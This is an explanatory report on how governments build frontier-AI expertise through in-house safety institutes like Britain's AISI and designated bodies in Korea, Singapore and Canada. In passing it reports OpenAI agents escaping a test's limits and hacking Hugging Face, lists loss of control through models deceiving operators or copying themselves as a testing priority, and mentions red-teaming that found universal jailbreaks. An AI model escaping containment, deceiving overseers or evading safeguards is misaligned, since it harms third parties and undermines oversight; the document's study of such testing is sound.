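# How governments build state-linked expertise for frontier AI policy

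## What state-linked expertise is and why governments want it for frontier AI

State-linked expertise is knowledge that policymakers get from bodies that a government founds, funds, designates, directs or appoints. National weather services and public health laboratories have long supplied it. Since 2023, governments have been building the same kind of capacity for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models and employ most of the people who understand them in detail. Some governments have responded by setting up technical institutes inside a ministry, while others rely on universities, think tanks or panels of outside scientists. There is disagreement about how close such experts should be to the politicians they advise.

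### Why a ministry's usual advisers fall short

A ministry in charge of bridges or medicines can ask professors, retired engineers and its own inspectors, most of whom learned from the same textbooks as people in the industry. Outsiders have less information about frontier AI. The company that trains a model holds its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training data, the results of internal tests and any unreleased versions. A university researcher can usually learn a good deal by querying the public version, but normally cannot see how the model behaves without its safeguards or what its successor can do. New models also arrive every few months, so an advisory committee that takes a year over its report may describe a model that is no longer in use.

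Some of what a tester might find bears on national security. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a comparison from about September 2024 by the Brussels think tank CFG, lists the dangers that concerned the British, American, Japanese and EU bodies: chemical and biological risks, cybercrime, and humans losing control of systems smarter than themselves. A minister would benefit from knowing that a model can guide an amateur towards a pathogen, but the details of that finding could also help the amateur. The state therefore needs people who can test for such dangers and keep the details secret.

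Legal powers do not close this gap. In *Who Can Change Course?*, Tran (2026) observes that regulators may hold strong powers but have too few qualified staff to use them, and asks whether a ministry can judge a system's performance independently of its supplier. The review covers 72 works that Tran selected and does not measure how many regulators have this problem.

Another argument for state-linked expertise is that it helps governments judge when to act. CFG contrasts two ways of governing a fast-moving technology. A government can gather information first and risk acting too late, or it can fix a direction early and risk guarding against the wrong hazards. CFG prefers to start with the first approach and stay able to switch quickly once uncertainty has fallen. That works only if someone in government can tell when it has fallen, which is arguably the purpose of the new institutes. A sceptic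 could answer that a permanent body for gathering information also gives ministers an ongoing reason to wait.

### Five jobs and what each requires

Governments ask several different things of AI experts, and it helps to keep them apart, because they call for different kinds of access.

Model evaluation means testing what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It needs model access more than any other job does, and the deeper tests need versions the public never sees. Testing whether a model can help with weapons also requires secret information, because the people who write the tests must know which information is dangerous, and states classify much of it. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a comparative report in which Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest argue that governmental status helps an institute obtain leading models for testing and gives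 it leverage over companies unwilling to comply.

An adviser to ministers needs their trust, knowledge of unannounced government plans, and sometimes intelligence about other states. The adviser rarely needs access to an unreleased model, because they can rely on tests run by others for the technical facts.

Reference research consists of reports that governments use as a common factual baseline, such as the International AI Safety Report. The writers can work from published literature, which suits this purpose because readers in other countries need to be able to check the sources. However, the reports mostly leave out what AI companies have not published.

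Standards work is open because the firms that will have to follow a standard expect a say in it. It can also influence other countries. Iyer notes that the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, influenced Japan's guidelines. Drafters still depend indirectly on evaluation, because a standard that prescribes a test is only as good as the test.

Experts need a mandate to speak for their government to foreign counterparts. A professor may know more than a foreign official but cannot commit a government to anything. The work also involves secrets when two states compare test results on an unreleased model, as Britain and the United States might under their partnership on model evaluations.

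So only evaluation strictly requires privileged access to models, and even then evaluators can do much useful work on public versions. A government can get advice or reference reports from people who have no agreement with any AI company. The case for bringing experts inside the state is strongest for testing and weakens with each item down the list, ending with diplomacy.

### The main forms

An *in-house institute* is a technical body inside a ministry or agency, staffed by public employees. *Designation* means that a government formally names an existing institution, often a university or a national laboratory, to perform a public advisory or research task. A *directed think tank* researches questions that political leaders or a ministry assign, and reports to them first. An *independent panel* consists of outside experts whom one or more governments appoint for a fixed term to advise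 in their personal capacity. Bodies *outside the state*, such as charities and private testing firms, are not strictly state-linked, but they are the natural comparison because governments read their work and sometimes buy it.

| Form | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the agenda | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house institute | The minister or agency head chooses the director; the institute hires public employees | The government, from the ministry's or agency's budget | The ministry, usually on the institute's proposals | The institute, with the ministry's consent; agreements with companies may restrict details |
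| Designated institution | Its own board or parent body; the government names the institution and not the people | The government for the public task, other funders for the rest | The government for the public task, the institution for its other research | The institution, unless the contract reserves some results |
| Directed think tank | Political leaders or the sponsoring ministry | The same sponsor, sometimes with contract income | The sponsor | The sponsor decides what leaves the building |
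| Independent panel | One or more governments, for a fixed term | Governments pay for the secretariat; members often keep their jobs elsewhere | Governments write the mandate; the panel decides how to fill it | The panel, in its own name |
| Body outside the state | Its own board | Donors, companies or clients, including governments | The body itself, within what its funders will support | The body itself, subject to its contracts |

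The table shows the usual arrangement, but actual bodies depart from it. The European Union's AI Office is an in-house regulator that sits inside the European Commission and enforces the AI Act. The Commission later gave it the duties of a safety institute as well, when governments announced a network of such institutes. CFG doubted that the combination would work, partly because a body that enforces the law against companies may find it harder to win their trust.

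In the table's money column, *core funding* means money for an institution's general running rather than a named project, which leaves its managers freer to choose what to study. A body at *arm's length* takes government money but keeps its own board and control over its staff and findings. Institutions with the same entry can still be funded very differently. According to CFG, the American institute depended on a yearly decision by Congress, while Canada had set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its own.

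### The spread of AI safety institutes

The in-house institute came first. Britain set up a taskforce on frontier models in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States founded its institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form a network. The EU's AI Office opened that month, and France's evaluation centre, a joint effort of Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national testing laboratory, opened in July. Singapore gave the role to a research centre that dated from 2022. By October 2024 Iyer counted seven jurisdictions with some version of an institute, and India was consulting on another. Araujo, Fort and Guest call the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave":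 technical government bodies concerned with safety, with almost no regulatory power. Iyer expected later institutes, especially in developing countries, to put more weight on innovation. Two of the first three institutes later changed their own names, the British one to the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and the American one to CAISI and then, by November 2026, to CAISSI.

### Where the adviser sits

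Political scientists call all the people and bodies that advise a government its *policy advisory system*. The standard way to classify them goes back to a 1995 chapter by John Halligan, an Australian scholar of public administration. It sorts advisers by location (in the public service, elsewhere in government, or outside it) and by how much control the government has over them. On this view, an adviser's influence comes from being close to government.

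How close a frontier AI body is to government doesn't determine how much control the government has over it. An in-house institute is both close and controlled. A directed think tank may be a separate legal entity but under tighter control than a civil service unit with statutory protection. Governments choose the members of an independent panel, then lose most of their control over it until the term ends.

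Craft and Howlett (2012), in *Policy formulation, governance shifts and policy influence*, argued that the older model was outdated because advice now comes from many more places and the line between technical advice from officials and political advice from partisans has blurred. They proposed that the influence of advice depends more on its content than on where it comes from. A follow-up article, *The dual dynamics of policy advisory systems* (2013), attributed the change to governments buying more advice from consultants and placing more partisan advisers inside ministries. The 2012 article ends with hypotheses for others to test, so its claim about influence is better treated as a serious proposal than as a finding.

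Frontier AI is an awkward case for both sides. If Araujo, Fort and Guest are right that governmental status helps testers get access to the models, then where experts work partly determines what they know, and those inside government can report things that outsiders could not have found out.

### The minister who cannot judge the expert

A minister who brings machine learning experts into government still knows less about the field than they do. In *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy*, Guston (1996) took this gap to be the central problem of science policy and described it with a framework that economists use for employers and managers. A *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*, who knows more about it. *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, treats the government as the principal and the scientific community as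 the agent.

A minister who relies on an expert faces two problems. Before the appointment, the minister cannot easily tell a good expert from a confident one (economists call this adverse selection). Afterwards, the minister cannot tell whether the expert has tested a model thoroughly or has shaded the result to please somebody (moral hazard). Frontier AI adds a further dependence, because the minister relies on the institute and the institute relies on the company, which may decide which version the testers see and for how long. An institute that will need the company's goodwill again has a reason to be gentle. This is one route to *capture*, the bending of a public body's judgement towards the interests of those it studies or those who fund it. Iyer reports this worry and notes that testers need good relations with the companies to get access at all.

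Guston concluded that scientific autonomy and scientific truth both survive the framework, though scientists might object that it treats them as hired hands. The essay on the social contract describes how the United States moved from trusting scientists to look after their own standards to "collaborative assurance", in which officials and scientists share the work of checking. A government building an AI institute must similarly decide how much to take on trust.

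### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

When a minister cannot check the science, the most useful tests of a good result come from research on environmental policy. Cash, Clark and colleagues proposed three in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), followed by a short journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

- **Credibility**: do the users believe that the information meets scientific and technical standards?
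- **Salience**: does it bear on a decision that they actually face, and does it arrive in time?
- **Legitimacy**: do they think the process was fair, and that it took account of the people whose interests are at stake?

All three are judgements by a particular audience, so a ministry may accept a report that a company or a foreign government rejects. Laypeople mostly judge credibility indirectly, from the process, the people involved and the organisation's record. CFG's comparison of AI institutes similarly measured how soon each had hired well-known researchers. This measures reputation and is little evidence of whether the institutes' tests were any good.

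Cash and colleagues argue that information has to meet a minimum standard on every test. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, answered questions that held little interest for the parties to the biodiversity treaty, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few scientists from their countries.

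Improving expertise by one criterion can weaken it by another. Suppose a minister must decide by Friday whether to object to the release of a model, and asks the government's testers whether the model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Their answer will be highly salient. But because the minister chose the question and the deadline, the company can say that the testers found what their employer wanted. If the testers had chosen their own questions and timetable, fewer people would doubt them, but their report might come too late for the decision.

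Sometimes the conflict is manageable. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state water managers chose the questions for a computer model of their aquifer, such as how a cap on pumping would affect depletion. Federal scientists kept their own peer review, and local brokers who answered to several parties carried messages between the two sides. Some water districts in Texas had no such ties, and by the late 1990s their managers were ready to regulate pumping but lacked evidence that would convince their constituents.

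Cash and colleagues say they found no formula for the balance, and their original cases all concern water, crops, climate and fish. Later researchers have applied the framework elsewhere, as in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*. It should transfer to AI reasonably well as a set of questions. The Nebraska remedy transfers less easily, because the district's own technicians could measure the wells, whereas an AI institute usually has to ask the company that owns an unreleased model for permission to examine it.

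## The case for a technical institute inside government

Supporters of in-house institutes begin their argument with this dependence on the companies. They expect governmental status to help an institute gain access to the companies, and they argue that public employees can do more with the test results. The fullest official version of their case is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), in which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented its new institute to Parliament.

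Part of the case rests on secrecy. The department concluded that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because tests for weapons risks draw on classified knowledge. In 2023, companies carried out most tests of the leading models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results. Competition law and worries about intellectual property also limited what rival companies told each other. The department hoped the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" and pass on what the others needed to know.

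The need for classified knowledge is a weaker argument for a government institute than the department claimed. States already give security clearance to defence contractors and to scientists in weapons laboratories, many of whom are not civil servants. Testers of dangerous capabilities need clearance and a secure place to work, but that alone doesn't settle who should employ them.

Speed and accountability are better reasons for the government to employ technical experts directly. A ministry that wants outside advice usually has to agree a contract or convene a committee, but it can ask its own staff to start the same day. This helps when a company offers a model for testing shortly before release. Officials also answer to a minister whom Parliament can question and voters can remove, whereas a charity answers to its donors and a testing firm to its clients.

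The strongest argument is probably that there are too few good testers to go round. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, explains why. A police force that buys face-matching software can look up its error rate and read about how such software fails, but a force that uses a general-purpose model to summarise witness statements has no agreed standard for a good summary, no established way to test for one and no earlier findings to use. Evaluating the tool properly therefore amounts to original research. If every force and ministry tried to hire its own evaluators, most would fail, and the rest would work alone on the same problems. For this reason, Relins and Birks call for a national safety infrastructure to produce the evidence centrally.

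Their proposal supports a central body more than an institute inside a ministry. They want the body to be independent and to have the authority to regulate police use of these models. They also argue that findings from one setting carry over poorly to another, which suggests a central team would still have to spend time in police stations before it could tell a force much.

British ministers also argue that government needs capability before it makes rules. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in evidence to a UK parliamentary committee that the government had concentrated first on public-sector capability, "not least through the AI Security Institute", so that it could then regulate quickly where things went wrong. Like CFG's advice to gather information first, this approach leaves open how much is enough.

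### How AISI is built

AISI grew out of the 2023 taskforce. Nate Burnikell, AISI's chief strategy officer, was the taskforce's head of safety and later led AISI's technical research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Until July 2026 AISI was a directorate of the science ministry. A directorate has no legal existence separate from its ministry, so a government can move it without passing a law.

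When Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026, he dissolved the science ministry and gave Narayan, the AI minister, a seat at Cabinet meetings, as The Straits Times reported in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the AI Security Institute among the bodies that moved to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the others. The institute joined a new unit there called the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Four months later, the institute's website still listed it as part of the abolished ministry.

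Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, has chaired the institute since it was a taskforce. Three directors have run it day to day in under three years, starting with Ollie Ilott. Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director in 2025, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). All three came from government, whereas the institute recruited its scientific leaders from companies and universities. Geoffrey Irving, its research director from early 2024, had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) noted.

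The science ministry originally set four priorities for testing:

- misuse of models for crime, cyberattacks or weapons
- harm to society, such as manipulation, bias and damage to democracy
- the strength of the safeguards around a model
- loss of control, for example through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself to other machines

The emphasis has since moved towards security. When the institute changed its name in February 2025, Hogarth announced a team on criminal misuse and closer work with the national security community, as UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the House of Lords that October, listed cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, but not bias. The institute has still kept up some of its work on society, including a large study of how AI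 models persuade people, published in *Science*.

AISI also researches how to make models safer and writes software for other testers. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations, which now comes with more than 100 ready-made tests. The Australian blog hey.paris reports that governments, companies and academics use it. Inspect may be the easiest part of AISI's work for outsiders to judge, because anyone can download the code.

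AISI has no regulatory power. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said at the outset that the institute would not determine regulation, take responsibility for decisions to release a model, or certify any model as safe. There was a scientific reason not to certify models. As Relins and Birks point out, the institute acknowledged in 2024 that evaluations could not yet give confident assurance of safety. Having no regulatory power may also help AISI win the companies' trust.

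But it means a company can receive a bad result and release the model anyway. Members of Parliament have pressed ministers on this repeatedly. When asked about giving AISI binding functions, Lloyd said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In April 2026 another member asked about compulsory independent assessments of systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered that AISI's role was to build evidence to inform the government's decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

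In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Afterwards, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from companies were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). By October, Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026) described the institute as being on "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder.

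### From a test to a decision

If AISI's testers discover a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards, several audiences could use the finding, and each would learn of it in a different way.

The developer needs the details because it can repair the fault. AISI has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test safeguards against biological misuse, with its staff acting as a malicious user from start to finish. According to hey.paris, these exercises revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, tricks that defeat a model's safeguards on almost any subject. AISI can't force a company to repair anything, so its influence at this stage comes from the quality of the finding and the company's wish to avoid a scandal.

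Ministries need to know what the finding means for them, but they can usually do without the exact wording of the trick. AISI was originally meant to work with a central team in the science ministry that would track AI risks and pass news about frontier AI to the rest of the government. AISI's directors can also write to the Prime Minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

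Foreign governments may learn what frontier models can do through partner institutes. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in May 2026 that provides for their institutes to share this information.

The public receives results last and in the least detail. AISI publishes some on its website, including a comparison of the hacking skills of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) with those of closed ones. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open models, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A minister can use a result like this without knowing how any of the attacks work. If dangerous skills reach freely available models within half a year, an agreement with a few companies to restrict their best models would delay public access to those skills by only about that long.

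### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025, AISI combined two years of test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By then it had tested more than 30 models. No single company could easily have compiled these results, because each mostly knows its own models.

hey.paris gives some of the main figures. On cybersecurity tasks, models went from succeeding less than 9% of the time in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. For the first time, a model completed a task that AISI rated as expert level, the kind that calls for up to ten years of experience. On software engineering tasks the success rate rose from below 5% to over 40%.

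AISI's report relies mainly on the institute's own tests, whereas the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat AISI houses, summarises published literature. Outsiders therefore have less chance to check AISI's report. Inspect helps somewhat, because other researchers can run similar tests on the public versions of the models, but they cannot repeat a test that uses classified knowledge or a model that the company never released.

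A rise from 9% to 50% on a set of tasks shows that the models have become much better at those tasks. It doesn't show how much more damage a real criminal could do, which depends on the defences of actual companies and hospitals and on whether the criminal could have managed without help. The direction and speed of the trend may be enough for a government that wants warning of rapid change, but a regulator deciding whether a particular model was too dangerous to sell would need more evidence.

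### The people who link AISI to the Prime Minister

Much of AISI's connection to the centre of government has come through a few people. The clearest example is Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer. BusinessCloud reported that Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, also made her his AI adviser in August 2025. She held both posts for a year.

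An adviser on AI normally learns about test results from a summary whose contents other officials have chosen. Leung helped build the research programme that produced the results, so she could tell the Prime Minister how far to trust a finding and tell the researchers which decisions were coming up. In Cash and colleagues' terms, this arrangement makes the research more salient but puts its credibility at some risk, because the person responsible for the evidence helps to shape policy that the evidence may later contradict. Leung's brief also went beyond safety. Narayan has credited her with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing "AI Growth Zones", areas where the government makes it easier to build data centres.

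Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government promised a new adviser "in due course". On 22 October Burnham was still looking for one, according to EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), which relayed a report in The Guardian. The new adviser was to cover frontier AI, public services and the effect of AI on jobs, especially for new graduates. There was no public sign of an appointment by the end of November. Because Leung had held both posts, the Prime Minister lost his adviser and the institute lost its technology chief at the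 same time.

The AI Taskforce that Leung now advises is a different body from the taskforce of 2023. Burnham created it in July 2026 to direct the government's whole AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) sets out its reporting lines. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister. Narayan leads it as minister, and the Taskforce reports to him and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, who heads the civil service. Its model is the Vaccines Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic, a small unit with a clear line to the Prime Minister.

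AISI and the Taskforce now share an office, although the announcement did not put either in charge of the other. They also share people. Ilott, AISI's first director, has run the Taskforce's staff as director general since August, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported. He ran the Prime Minister's private office before joining AISI, according to AI Standards Hub's *Ollie Ilott*.

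De Zoete moved in the opposite direction. Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* records that he was the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until July 2024 and led the work to set up the institute he now directs. His background is more political than one would expect of the head of a testing laboratory. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, recalls that he advised a Conservative education secretary and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. A Labour government nevertheless brought him back, which suggests that ministers of both parties value someone who knows both AI and how government works. An institute whose senior staff move to and from the Prime Minister's office will rarely struggle to be heard there, but outsiders may find it harder to tell its scientific judgements from political ones.

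### Coordination in Japan and a late start in Australia

Japan chose a different design for the institute it set up in February 2024, which still operates under its original name. The institute is based in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry, and brings together several ministries and national research institutes. Early on, it produced guides for others, including one on testing a model's safeguards by attacking them.

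A coordinating institute suits a country where the expertise already exists but is spread across laboratories. Each ministry keeps its own experts and responsibilities, and the institute saves the ministries from writing separate guidance. But an institute that borrows its experts has less capacity of its own when a company offers a new model at short notice. AISI's design handles that situation better, though it requires hiring a large technical staff away from other employers.

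Australia began much later. Its industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced an institute on 25 November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding and promised it would open in early 2026. Job advertisements described a wide remit covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control, influence over public opinion, and broader risks from the spread of general-purpose systems.

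The institute was still being set up in May 2026. ABC News (2026) reported that Kate Conroy had started that month as its first general manager. The industry department, where the institute sits, gave her title as general manager for AI governance and described her team as "working to establish" the institute. In Canberra that same month, Narayan signed the memorandum between the two institutes. It allows them to exchange staff as well as information, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Borrowing from AISI is a sensible way to begin for a body with little experience of its own.

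Australia faces a harder problem in deciding what to test. Britain has Google DeepMind, whereas Australia mostly imports its models. If the institute can examine them only after their release elsewhere, hey.paris argues, its work will be closer to documentation than to prevention. The blog suggests questions that foreign institutes are unlikely to answer, such as how the systems in Australian public services handle Indigenous names, regional accents and local regulations. This work is useful, but it needs little secret knowledge and no unreleased models, so the case for doing it inside a ministry is weaker.

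### Can the institute criticise its own minister?

The main objection to an in-house institute is that its staff work for the people whose policies they may need to criticise. A British civil servant who thinks a policy is dangerous can tell the minister privately, but is generally expected to keep quiet in public. The minister can also reorganise the institute and controls its budget. These pressures can matter even if no minister suppresses a report, because researchers who know what would be unwelcome may study something else.

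AISI's move in July 2026 strengthened the objection. AISI is now in the same office as the Taskforce, which is meant to spread AI through public services and use it to raise economic growth. If AISI found that a model on which ministers had built a popular programme was easy to manipulate, the finding would embarrass colleagues in that office, and both bodies ultimately answer to the same Prime Minister.

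The publication rules in the institute's founding paper do little to restrain ministers, although defenders cite such rules, along with the institute's scientific reputation, as a safeguard. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that AISI would make its work available to the world and share its findings "appropriately" with policymakers, companies, other countries and the public, but it did not define "appropriately". None of these commitments sets a deadline or gives the director a right to publish over a minister's objection. They express an intention to be open, which a later minister could interpret narrowly without breaking any promise.

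Reputation is probably the stronger restraint. AISI's researchers could find work at AI companies or universities, and scientists who care about their standing would not stay long at an institute known for hiding results. Some findings are also hard to hide because the developer knows about them, and a partner institute may too. A minister who suppressed one would risk a leak, resignations and less trust in later reports. This restraint works best for important findings that several people know about, and much less well when a study was never started.

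There is some evidence that people at the top of AISI can speak out. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported that after Burnham broke up the science ministry, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. He was criticising a decision by the new Prime Minister that affected his own institute, and the announcement of Leung's new post two months later showed no sign of a rift. But a junior researcher with an awkward test result is in a weaker position than Hogarth, who is the chair, has a career outside government to return to, and was talking about how ministers organise their departments.

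The letter of November 2026 is less of a test than it may seem, because it helped Burnham's argument for an international agreement on AI. It warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham himself asked AISI to publish it, on the day he called for the agreement.

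Being accountable to ministers has not always made AISI accountable to Parliament either. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for its inquiry into AI and the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter sent to de Zoete on 7 September, the committee's chair complained that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that the institute had then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026). The institute had changed its ministry and its director in the meantime, which may explain the delay.

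One remedy would be to keep the testers in the public sector but move them further from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described media reports that the previous government planned to do this through an AI bill, which would have made AISI an arm's-length body and turned the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. Giving the institute its own board and a statutory right to publish would answer most of the objection. But the institute would lose some of its closeness to the Prime Minister, which is part of what makes the in-house design attractive. Burnham's reorganisation instead brought AISI closer to the Prime Minister by moving it from a ministry into his own office.

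## The case for designating and funding existing institutions

A government that wants its experts to have some independence from ministers can also designate an institution that already has its own board. The researchers stay with their current employer, and the institution continues its other projects.

Much of the appeal of designating an existing institution is practical. An in-house institute starts without staff and has to persuade people to work for a ministry. A university already employs people who can design an experiment, and some who would never join a ministry will give it two days a week if they can keep their laboratory and their students. A designated institution also starts with some credibility, in Cash and colleagues' sense of the term, whereas a new agency has to earn it through its reports. But a reputation covers only the fields in which researchers earned it, so a centre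 known for its work on data privacy does not become an authority on pathogens when a minister designates it.

Supporters also argue that experts can judge more independently when they work outside government. A professor who finds a flaw in a system that ministers favour can publish without their permission, and they have no say in her promotion. A civil servant at AISI has less protection. But the professor's job security still depends on her university's income, and a university that relies on government grants may worry that her criticism will put them at risk.

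The arrangement suits open work, such as reference research and standards, better than tests that involve weapons secrets, because visitors come and go on a campus.

### South Korea's two institutions

South Korea has written designation into law. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which supports the AI industry and imposes safety duties on companies, in December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The science minister designates an institution as the AI policy centre under Article 11 but operates the AI safety institute under Article 12, according to the amended text published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026).

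A minister can designate an institution by announcement, without a statute. But a statute sets out who may make the designation and for what purpose, and the institution can cite it when a new minister arrives. Korea's Act leaves much of the detail to an enforcement decree, which the cabinet can change without going back to parliament.

One would expect the decree to set rules on eligibility and selection. In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that the decree would cover designating the policy centre and operating the safety institute, and invited comments from 12 November to 22 December 2025. The ministry's summary of the draft describes neither the standard that a candidate must meet nor the grounds for withdrawing the designation, but it describes companies' duties in some detail, including how long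 they must keep documents.

The ministry designated the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public agency it already oversaw, on 29 April 2026. NIA's head, Kim Hyung-chul, called it the first and only designation of a public institution (Han, *AI G3 이끌 싱크탱크 첫발*, 2026). The agency was an obvious candidate. It had published the draft decree and guidelines on its website, and when the Act took effect it was one of four expert bodies behind a new advice desk for companies, alongside the safety institute, a telecommunications standards association and a research institute for information and communications policy (ZDNet Korea, *정부, AI기본법 지원데스크 가동*, 2026). A ministry that picks a long-standing partner knows what kind of work to expect, but it is less likely to hear something new than if it had picked a university.

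NIA's centre has four tasks:

- helping the government to write and carry out its national AI plan
- measuring how AI affects the economy, employment, industry, safety and inclusion
- following AI policy and technology at home and abroad
- researching law, including the Act's lower-level rules and guidelines

Some of these tasks conflict. The centre will help ministries design AI projects and estimate their budgets, but it will also collect evidence on whether the spread of AI benefits people. If its surveys showed that AI was costing young graduates their jobs, that would reflect badly on policies the centre had helped to plan. It will also supply Korean data to international rankings such as Stanford University's AI Index so that they reflect the country's competitiveness accurately, which is a reasonable service for a public agency but closer to representing the government than to checking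 it.

Korea may have been able to move quickly because it drew on existing staff. The centre opened on 30 June with 59 people in five teams. NIA's existing AI policy office runs it, and Kang (2026), in *인공지능정책센터 출범*, expected the head of that office to lead it. The designation came about three months after the Act took effect, and the centre opened about two months later. By contrast, Australia's in-house institute, announced in November 2025, was still being set up six months later. But if most of the 59 already worked at NIA, the designation gave them a new title and a clearer mandate without adding much to the state's expertise.

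A designation also needs rules for ending it. A good scheme would set a term, have someone other than the sponsor review the work, and give the institution notice and a chance to reply before it lost the title. The ministry would also have reason to avoid a sudden break, because NIA plans to repeat its measurements over many years, and a successor that changed the questions would make the earlier figures much less useful. The longer a designated institution holds such a task, the harder it is to replace, even if the decree allows it.

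The safety institute opened in November 2024, before the Act was signed, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*. Its host, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, is a large government-funded laboratory that already had engineers, and the institute did not have to wait for parliament to pass the Act. Article 12 later provided a legal basis for operating the institute, according to a ministry announcement carried in Smart City Korea's *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024).

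This institute matters more for frontier AI than the policy centre does. The draft decree applied the Act's safety duties to systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest models. To enforce those duties, the ministry needs someone who can tell whether a company has really assessed its model's risks. There is some time to prepare, because the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, except in cases such as deaths or serious human rights violations.

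Korea may end up with more than two institutions, since the amended Act also has articles on establishing and supporting AI research institutes. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reported that the government had approved a revised decree on 14 July, a week before the amendments were due to take effect.

In both Korean cases, the state chose a body it already funded. The employer is legally separate from the ministry but has little financial independence. Designation can even come with tight political control, as it does for China's state-backed think tanks.

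### Singapore, Canada and India

Singapore made the quickest switch. On 22 May 2024, during the week of the Seoul summit, its Infocomm Media Development Authority named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI safety institute. The authority and the National Research Foundation had set up the centre in 2022 with S$50 million. Its researchers worked on technologies that let people share and use data safely, which is related to testing AI models but requires different skills. The new role covered testing and evaluation, safe model design, checks on AI-generated content, and governance.

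The Singaporean scheme could start at once because the government had funded the institution two years earlier. A country without such a centre could announce the same scheme but would have nobody to do the work. The university still employs the researchers and the authority makes the policy decisions, so ministers can disagree with the researchers without overruling their own officials.

Canada's government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute has two research streams, which differ in who chooses the projects. CIFAR, a research charity that has coordinated much of the national AI strategy since 2017, runs the first. Researchers propose projects, CIFAR selects among them, and the successful applicants stay at their universities. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, runs the second, in which the government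 sets the projects.

This arrangement is a sensible way to help ministers who need results quickly. The government can send urgent questions to its own laboratory and leave CIFAR's researchers to study problems that no official has thought of. The weakness is that a grant programme produces papers by many separate teams. If a company offered an unreleased model for two weeks of testing, CIFAR could not tell professors at several universities to set aside their teaching to test it.

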